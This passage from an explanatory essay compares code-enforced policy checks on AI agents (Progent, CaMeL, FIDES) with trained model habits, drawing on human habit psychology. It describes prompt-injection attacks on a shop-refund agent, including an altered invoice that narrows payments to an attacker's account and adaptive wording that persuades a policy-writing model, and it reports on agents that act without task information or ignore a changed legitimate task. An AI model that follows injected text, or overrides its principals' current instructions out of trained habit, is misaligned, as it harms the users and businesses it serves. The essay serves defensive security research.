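The invoice also shows a gap in the guarantee. Before the agent reads it, the policy has to allow payments to any account, because nobody has told the agent which account to pay. After reading the altered invoice, the policy writer may restrict payments to the account it names. Progent applies this change without asking anyone because it narrows the policy, and the attacker's account becomes the only one the agent may pay. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs. A fixed list of approved accounts would stop this attack, but with the same drawback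 for new suppliers as before.

### Why persuasion doesn't change the checker

A trained habit and a policy check can both stop a $500 refund, but an attacker has to defeat them in different ways. Let M(x) be the tool call that the model requests after reading text x. If a policy P is fixed in advance, the program executes M(x) only when it belongs to A(P), so for any text x

harm from the executed call ≤ max harm(c) over all c in A(P)

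The right-hand side contains neither x nor the model, so the limit doesn't rise however long an attacker searches for better wording, or if the developer switches to a weaker model. A trained habit has no such bound, because the weights that produce it also process x. This is why adaptive attackers could break defences inside the model.

Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, against adaptive injections in coding tasks. The attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. By contrast, a fixed rule against refunds above $100 blocks the hundredth request for $500 just as it blocks the first. But if the policy has a gap, an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

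When a model writes the policy after reading untrusted text, P depends on x. The limit becomes the most harmful call in A(P(x)), and the attacker can try to raise that limit by persuading the model. Narisetty and colleagues tested this weakness in Progent, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both agent and policy writer, with policy expansions left on. Their adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, to get the policy writer to permit it. They paired eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments with every attack goal in that environment, and repeated the whole test three times.

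| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Mean user tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did slightly worse on average than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues caution that it may have been weak, since wording that made the action look harmless to the policy writer probably also made the agent less likely to carry it out. They also used a single template, which they wrote by hand with Progent in mind and didn't revise after each failure, so the attack was much weaker than those Nasr and colleagues used against defences inside the model.

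Only the banking and Slack results are informative about Progent, because the small model ignored the planted instructions in the office tasks even without a defence, adding a zero to every column of the averages. The averages also hide the result in banking, the environment most like the shop's, where the adaptive attack succeeded about twice as often as the standard one. That increase is slightly more than one standard deviation, although Narisetty and colleagues put it within one and consider it too small to matter. With three runs of a small test, it could still be chance.

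Shi and colleagues had already tried three adaptive attacks on the policy writer, including an automated one, and none raised the success rate much. Narisetty and colleagues put those results at roughly 0.5% to 4.2%, close to their own. Neither group tried an attack designed to use only calls that the policy allows. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle, and their paper hasn't been peer reviewed.

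In this test, the defended agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task and completed far fewer tasks. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, found that Progent hardly affects usefulness. The weaker policy writer may explain much of the difference.

### What a correct checker still lets through

All these systems are designed mainly to stop attacks by third parties, and they normally treat the user's request as honest. In the shop, the user is the customer. If a customer demands $180, a planner that trusts the request will write a plan to pay it, and the code will carry out that plan. Labelling the customer's messages untrusted doesn't help much, because FIDES would then block every refund that a customer asks for.

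A limit that doesn't depend on the request protects the shop from its customers. Progent supports such limits through generic policies, which a developer writes by hand and which policies written for a single task can't override. But Progent's rules check the arguments of one call, so a rule against refunds above $100 would still allow two $90 refunds on the same coat. To stop this, the payment function has to add up what the shop has already refunded on that order. Costa and colleagues say their system could check whole sequences of actions as well as single calls, but they didn't build this.

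Blocking tool calls also doesn't control what the agent writes. The agent could still tell a customer that the shop has approved a $500 refund, leaving an employee to deal with the complaint when no money arrives. A check can't make the agent act either, so planted text like Tracebit's decoys could still stop it from issuing a valid refund.

The protection also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues wrote wrapper functions that labelled each tool's results, and marked a type of data as untrusted whenever one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but a shop has no list of the attacks it will face. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it, so a missing label leaves a gap without producing an error. Text that an employee pastes from a stranger's email into a request is also treated as trusted.

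Having a person approve doubtful actions, as the manager does for large refunds, avoids some of these problems. But people who approve dozens of requests a day stop reading them closely, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a safety risk in itself.

### How widely developers use these designs

In September 2026, security specialists from AWS (Amazon's cloud business) and the SANS Institute (a security training organisation) published guidance for companies that already run agents. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* summarises it. The guidance warns that people can bypass or override prompts, and states that "the model is never the control." If a customer may see only their own orders, the database query should return only those orders, so that the others never enter the model's context.

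The specialists consider blocking every tool call unless a rule allows it the most important design choice for securing agents. They name two existing tools, Cedar and Open Policy Agent, that companies can use to run such rules at scale. They also recommend that a person approve every high-impact action, however confident the system is. The shop's refund limit fits this advice well because the payment function can enforce it without interpreting the conversation.

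The more ambitious designs have spread much less. An article in SC Media, written by a practitioner at the security company Sophos some time after April 2026, reports that no version of CaMeL is ready for production use and that no mainstream agent program, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot's agent, has adopted CaMeL or the two-model design. Most of these programs offer sandboxing, which limits the files and network addresses an agent can reach, but users usually have to turn it on. A sandbox also can't stop an agent from misusing a tool it needs for its job, so it wouldn't prevent a wrong refund.

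Checks on individual tool calls are easier to add to an existing agent. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to several popular agent frameworks, in some cases just by routing the agent's traffic through a separate program. CaMeL and FIDES, by contrast, require developers to rebuild how the agent plans, and someone has to decide how far to trust each data source.

The boundary between code and model may also become less clear. On its security blog, AWS recommends enclosing agents in a "security box" of deterministic controls that every action must pass through. It expects that specialised AI agents might replace some of those controls over time, using new information to judge what other agents should be allowed to do. Such a supervisor could adapt to cases the fixed rules don't cover, such as a legitimate invoice from a new supplier. But if it has to read the invoice to decide, an attacker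 can again try to manipulate it through the text.

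## Where does the comparison with human reflexes and habits break down?

There are reasons to doubt both that human habits are secure and that a model's trained habits resemble them. Both would have to be true for the comparison with people to support the hypothesis that a routine resists override better than a written rule. Much of that hypothesis's appeal comes from human examples, such as a cashier who has called the manager about every large refund for ten years and seems harder to talk out of calling than one who read the policy this morning.

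### Reflex, habit and skill

A reflex is a built-in response to a particular stimulus. *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes*, a set of course notes from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, gives examples such as blinking at a puff of air and kicking when tapped below the knee.

A habit is a learned response to a cue. When people repeat a rewarded action in a stable setting, their memory gradually links the action to the setting, as Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) explain in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*. Eventually the setting brings the action to mind without the goal that first motivated it. Someone who always wears a seatbelt reaches for it when they get into a car, without thinking about safety. People can still stop themselves if they have enough time and a good enough reason.

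Like a habit, a skill comes from practice, but a person can adjust it to suit the occasion. One cashier may flinch at a shout (a reflex), reach for the phone when she sees a large refund (a habit), and choose her words to calm an angry customer (a skill).

### How psychologists test for a habit

Watching the cashier doesn't reveal whether she calls the manager out of habit or because she wants approval. Psychologists try to separate the two with outcome devaluation, in which they make the result of an action unwanted and check whether the action continues.

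In Anthony Dickinson's experiments, published in 1985, a rat learned to press a lever for food. An experimenter can then devalue the food by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with mild illness. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing it no longer produces food, so that the rat can't learn from receiving it again and the test shows only the effect of the earlier training. The rat should press less if it presses because it wants the food, but carry on if the sight of the lever triggers the pressing.

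Many human versions of the test use a simple score,

D = R_valued − R_devalued

where R_valued is the number of responses for a reward the person still wants and R_devalued the number for one they no longer want. Researchers treat a D near zero as evidence of habit.

Rats with extensive training kept pressing a lever for food they no longer valued, but less often than before. *Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science* takes this to mean that habit and goal together influence the same action.

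Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues review the objections to the test in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*. The test infers a habit when an animal responds equally for wanted and unwanted rewards, but an animal that was confused or apathetic, or that never learned which action earned which reward, would also do this. Small samples make it easy to miss a real difference. Group averages can also hide habits. In one human study, about two thirds of participants responded equally for wanted and unwanted food, yet the group's average responses for the two differed enough to suggest that people were pursuing goals.

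In the laboratory, habits also form only under particular conditions. Rats form them faster when rewards depend on elapsed time than on the number of presses, and rats that learn two actions for two different rewards don't form them. Watson and colleagues see this as a problem for applying the results to people, who form habits with many choices available.

Passing the test doesn't prove that an animal plans ahead, either. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes an alternative called the successor representation, in which an agent stores how often it expects to reach each future state from its present one. The value of the present state s is then

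V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

summed over future states s′, where M is the stored expectation and R the current reward. If the food loses its value, R changes and V falls immediately, so the agent stops pressing without working through the consequences. It would adapt much more slowly if the lever began to lead somewhere else, because that changes M.

### Action slips

The evidence is less consistent in people than in rats. In one experiment, participants with long training kept responding for a food they had just eaten to the point of discomfort. But de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits by overtraining healthy people, and failed each time.

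Wood and colleagues think the failures arise because people form the habit and then suppress it. They point to action slips, in which a person intends one thing but does the familiar thing instead. People report six or seven of these a week. After the United Kingdom banned smoking in pubs, for instance, habitual smokers described starting to light up there.

In a laboratory study, participants practised pressing a particular key for each of several unfamiliar letters, then learned that the correct keys had changed. They mastered the new keys easily but went back to the old ones when they had to answer very quickly.

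Wood and colleagues also reanalysed three experiments that other researchers had offered as evidence against habits. Participants had learned to press left or right for pictures of fruit to earn points. When the experimenters changed which responses earned points, the participants changed their answers, but the reanalysis found that they were slower on the items designed to create habits, as if they first had to hold back the old response. The published coefficients imply that this delay was about 200 milliseconds on the first trial after the change and had almost disappeared by the 36th.

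This is suggestive but not conclusive. The analysis covers only trials after the change, so the slower items may have been harder all along. Wood and colleagues also acknowledge that participants had practised every item extensively, which makes the comparison between habit and non-habit items less clear.

### Are human habits secure?

Some human habits resist persuasion. In one study that Wood and colleagues describe, people read a message about the health risks of sugar and then tasted drinks. Some had first done a tiring task, which made the message more convincing. Yet the tired participants who habitually drank sugary drinks kept drinking them, even though the message had changed their attitudes. This is close to what the hypothesis predicts, but here the habit was the problem and the argument against it was sound.

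A good habit can protect people too, as long as its cue is present. In another experiment, hungry participants practised choosing carrots whenever they saw a certain abstract image. When they were later offered chocolate sweets as an alternative, those with extensive practice were more likely to stay with carrots if the image was on the screen. In a cinema, people who habitually ate popcorn there ate it even when it was stale and they disliked it. In a meeting room, they behaved like everyone else and ate more fresh popcorn than stale.

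These results suggest two ways to exploit a person's habit. An attacker can remove the cue, as when a customer avoids the word "refund", or supply it in the wrong circumstances. A phishing email, a forged message that tries to obtain passwords or money, can supply the cue by looking like a routine request, which an employee may open and answer out of habit. Repetition can also weaken a useful response through habituation. People who see the same security warning many times tend to stop noticing it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw the same danger in asking people to approve dozens of an agent's actions a day.

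Time pressure, stress and fatigue make people rely more on their habits, good or bad. Time pressure from a scammer might therefore protect the shop if its cashier's habit is to call the manager, but harm it if her habit is to give customers what they ask for.

Built-in responses are no safer. Herring gull chicks peck at a red spot on a parent's bill to get food. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that a thin red rod with white bands drew more pecks than a realistic model of a gull's head. Biologists call such an exaggerated cue a supernormal stimulus. The chick responds to only a few features of the parent, so an object that exaggerates those features can trigger the response. Tracebit's context bombs resemble a supernormal stimulus.

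### The fast-food worker

*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, takes a more favourable view of human defences. Its example is a drive-through worker who wouldn't hand over the contents of the cash drawer to a customer who told them to ignore their instructions. The essay attributes this to three layers of defence. Instinct gives people a rough sense of what is abnormal or risky. Social learning teaches them whom to trust. Job training teaches them which procedures to follow and when to ask someone senior.

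Only the third layer closely resembles the shop's refund habit. The essay also describes an "interruption reflex" that makes people pause and reconsider when something feels wrong. This isn't strictly a reflex, and it works by stopping automatic behaviour. On this account, people are hard to manipulate partly because they can break out of a routine, which is nearly the opposite of the hypothesis.

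The essay includes a counterexample to its own optimism. In the 1990s and 2000s, a caller posing as a police officer persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search employees. Instinct, social norms and workplace training all failed during a long phone call. The deceived managers were the people other workers would normally consult about a doubtful request. Similarly, if a shop's agent refers every large refund to the manager, a fraudulent request can still succeed if the manager is deceived.

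The essay presents no measurements of how often people or models fall for such tricks, but a recent experiment gives some support to its claim that models proceed when a person would ask. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" partway through simulated tasks. The prompt included the option of asking a question instead of acting. GPT-5.6-Sol still took an ordinary action in 81% of responses in a simulated household, 37% in a science laboratory and 95% in an online shop.

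How often an agent acted depended strongly on the surrounding context. In the household, GPT-5.6-Sol acted 99.7% of the time when its previous steps suggested an obvious next one, such as opening a cupboard after carrying an object to it, but only 28.9% when they left a choice open. Noticing that it lacked information about the task didn't necessarily stop an agent. In the online shop, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acknowledged this lack in 920 of its 960 ordinary actions. Some of these actions may have been reasonable guesses, since the agents could still see what they had been doing. A worker who lost the instructions halfway through an order might also finish the obvious step before asking.

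### One network for habits and language

Persuasion can't stop the knee-jerk reflex because its signal passes through the spinal cord, which doesn't process language. The closest equivalent in an agent is code that rejects a payment regardless of what the conversation contains.

A trained habit in a model has no such separation, since the same weights also process the customer's message. Even human habits are more separate from deliberate choice. Watson and colleagues describe experiments in which disabling one part of a rat's dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain, made its behaviour habitual. Disabling a neighbouring part made habitual behaviour goal-directed again. The two systems interact, but researchers can disrupt one while much of the other keeps working.

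Something similar may be possible in models. Shah and colleagues found a single direction in a model's activations that largely controlled a trained refusal. However, the attacker's text still passes through the layers that compute the activation along that direction, so locating a habit doesn't isolate it from persuasion.

### Identical copies

A con artist who fails with one cashier has to find another, who will have different experience and instincts. The first cashier may remember the attempt and warn her colleagues.

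Unless the program saves a record of a failed attempt, the model has no access to it after the conversation ends, so an attacker can try again on an identical copy. An attacker with access to the same model elsewhere can also practise without the shop's knowledge. Once a message works, it has a good chance of working at every shop that uses the same model with similar instructions. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that identical copies given the same input may act differently, because a model draws its words partly at random. So even a message that has just failed may be worth sending again.

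Copies also help the defender. Schulz and Scheuber value them because researchers can compare a model that had a certain experience with exactly the same model without it. A shop can test thousands of attacks on copies before a customer tries one, and a developer's correction fixes every copy that receives the update.

### Practice without learning

People form habits through repetition, so the cashier's thousandth call to the manager comes more easily than her first. A model's weights normally stay fixed during use, so handling a thousand refunds doesn't make its trained habit stronger or weaker.

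Behaviour can still become more persistent within one long conversation. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) reports tests in which agents pursued a different goal for a time before they were due to return to the one in their system prompt. The longer they pursued it, the further the goals they stated at the end had moved from the original. This resembles overtraining in a rat, but the drift depends on the context, because the agents' weights didn't change. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish states that depend on the context from those stored in the weights by starting a new conversation with nothing carried over. That would remove the drift but not a trained habit, and nothing comparable would rid a person of a habit overnight.

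### The cue and the counter-instruction

In Dickinson's experiments, the lever was the rat's cue to press, and an upset stomach might be its reason to stop. The rat perceived the two through different senses and at different times. The shop's agent receives everything as text, so a single customer message can contain the cue for the refund habit, a reason to ignore it, and a false description of the situation.

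This gives the attacker unusual control. Breaking a person's cinema habit requires getting them out of the cinema, but a customer can avoid an agent's refund habit just by describing the payment differently, if training has tied the habit to a word, as in shortcut learning. Con artists have sometimes controlled a victim's whole environment. The essay on Schneier's site mentions Depression-era teams that built entire fake businesses. Changing an agent's setting with a forged order note takes far less work.

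### Is a language model all procedural memory?

If a language model had only procedural memory, all its behaviour would be something like habit or skill, and the comparison with people would be simpler. In *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need*, Wheeler and Jeunen (2025) argue that models are roughly like this. They compare training to piano practice, in which repetition strengthens connections in the basal ganglia, a brain region involved in habits. They conclude that models can complete familiar patterns but need separate systems for facts and associations to cope with changing situations.

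Training is slow, like practice, but models also do things that a purely procedural system shouldn't be able to do. A developer can write a new refund limit in one sentence, and the model can state it and usually apply it on the next call, which in people would be a sign of declarative memory. Models can also answer questions about facts from their training data, and Badhe and colleagues class the weights as semantic memory. Wheeler and Jeunen's treatment of recalled facts as patterns of words doesn't show that the weights contain only procedures.

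They also describe the mechanism imprecisely when they write that training refines a model's attention weights. Training fixes the model's parameters, which the model then uses to calculate new attention weights for each text. A sentence in the context can therefore redirect the model immediately, without practice.

### A devaluation test for an agent

*A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) matches habit to model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent selects actions because they earned rewards before, and goal-directed behaviour to model-based learning, in which an agent predicts what each action will lead to. Watson and colleagues report the objection that habit differs from model-free learning, because a model-free agent still chooses by stored values, whereas a true habit links a cue to a response regardless of value.

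Schulz and Scheuber propose a more direct test, a version of Dickinson's experiment for a language-model agent. The agent earns rewards for giving certain responses to certain cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer. The researchers then make one reward worthless, by setting it to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it is now worthless. They present the cues again without feedback and see whether each copy still gives the old response.

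Schulz and Scheuber designed the test to find out whether people behave compulsively because they have a weak grasp of what each action leads to or because habit has become too strong. The two explanations predict different results.

| Test | If goal-directed control is weak | If habit is too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Compare brief and long training | The old response persists about equally after both | It persists only after long training |
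| Ask which response earns which reward | The agent's knowledge is poor | The agent's knowledge is intact |
| Silence the pathway from cue to response | The old response persists | The agent stops giving it |

Schulz and Scheuber consider the last test, silencing part of the network, the most informative. A language model has read many descriptions of habits, so it might reproduce the expected behaviour without having formed one. Silencing part of the network changes how the model works without changing the text it reads, so the text can't explain a difference in behaviour. But researchers can do this only if they can tell the habit's pathway apart from the rest of the network. To check whether training was responsible for the behaviour, Schulz and Scheuber would also give an untrained copy a written account of the training. If that copy behaved the same way, reading about the habit would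 be enough to explain the behaviour.

In the shop's version, training could reward the agent for asking the manager about large refunds. The developer would then announce that the manager's approval no longer has any effect. An agent that kept asking would be acting from habit. Putting the same announcement in a customer's message would also be useful, because the shop wants its agent to believe the developer and ignore the customer. If the habit withstood both announcements, the agent would seem secure, but the developer would be unable to correct it.

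Nobody appears to have run this experiment on a language-model agent. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes related tests on a reinforcement-learning agent that didn't use language. Pressing a lever gave a reward of 1 unit half the time, while doing something else always gave 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, pressing stopped producing a reward. The test measured how likely the agent was to press after another 750 trials. It therefore examined how well the agent unlearned the action from experience, not whether it responded to a loss of value before any new experience.

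Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, took another approach. They estimated how well a model could do a task if it used all its abilities, and compared this with how well it did:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

Here R is the model's average score, R₀ the score from random actions and R* the estimated score with full use of its abilities. Most of the models Everitt and colleagues tested, all now old, scored below 1. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cautions that an agent may fail because it can't do a task, not because it ignores its goal, which is why it matters to take abilities into account. But a low GD doesn't show that a habit is the cause. Everitt and colleagues also counted how often a model repeated a measurement, as a sign of persistence, but admitted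 that the model might just be stuck in a loop.

### What happens when the task changes

Liu and colleagues also ran the closest experiment to a devaluation test. They fine-tuned seven open models on records of agents completing tasks. They then took a moment from a recorded task and changed only the task, so that the recorded next action was wrong. For example, the agent might be on a product page where the recorded action was to select blue, while the new task was to select red. The table shows how often some of the models still took the old action.

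| Model | Setting | Before fine-tuning | After 20 updates | After 800 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Household | 0.6% | 3.5% | 14.3% |
| | Online shop | 7.4% | 5.5% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Household | 2.6% | 11.1% | 42.9% |
| | Online shop | 0.1% | 3.4% | 19.5% |
| Ministral-8B | Household | 6.0% | 14.0% | 55.0% |
| | Online shop | 4.9% | 1.9% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Online shop | 10.0% | 10.3% | 8.6% |

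The old action became more common in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and setting. The only exception was Qwen3-4B in the online shop. The figures before fine-tuning may be too low, because Liu and colleagues counted unreadable answers as not taking the old action. But the old action also became more common in the same 20 combinations between 20 and 800 updates. During training, the models' attention generally shifted from the task description towards what they were currently shown.

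Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on examples that restated the task before each action, but this didn't solve the problem. In one case, the model restated that two phones belonged in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer, as in the original record.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning can produce something like a habit, but the experiment differs from devaluation. Dickinson's rats kept the same task and stopped valuing its reward, whereas these agents received a new task. The new task was legitimate, so the experiment measures how often training makes an agent ignore the person it should obey. Nobody tried to persuade the agents, so the results can't show whether the same persistence would protect them from an attacker.

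The effect isn't an unavoidable result of training. Liu and colleagues added a penalty based on the ratio

ρ = L_new / L_old

where L_old measures how poorly the model predicts the recorded answer under its original task, and L_new does the same under a similar but different task. A ratio near 1 means that the task makes little difference to the prediction. The penalty applies whenever ρ falls below its value at the start of training. It made Qwen3-8B less likely to repeat the old action, and raised its average success on unfamiliar kinds of task from 42.5% to 47.6%.

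### Analogues for the parts of an agent

| Part of the agent | Nearest human analogue | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Trained habit | A habit, or a skill when the model adjusts it to the task | It forms in training and not through use, and it's the same in every copy |
| System prompt | A note that someone with amnesia rereads before each step | The customer's words reach the model in the same stream of text |
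| Stored routine | A checklist or recipe | A program decides when to show it, and an outsider may have written part of it |
| Enforced routine | None in the mind; a reflex shares only its immunity to argument | It runs outside the model and works even if the model "wants" to pay |

The patient H.M. is a closer match for an agent than the experienced cashier is, because H.M. received his instructions again each time he did the mirror task. Changing those instructions could have redirected him without weakening his skill.

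The enforced routine corresponds to a till that won't open for more than $100 without the manager's key, rather than to anything in the cashier herself. It would protect the shop equally well on her first day.
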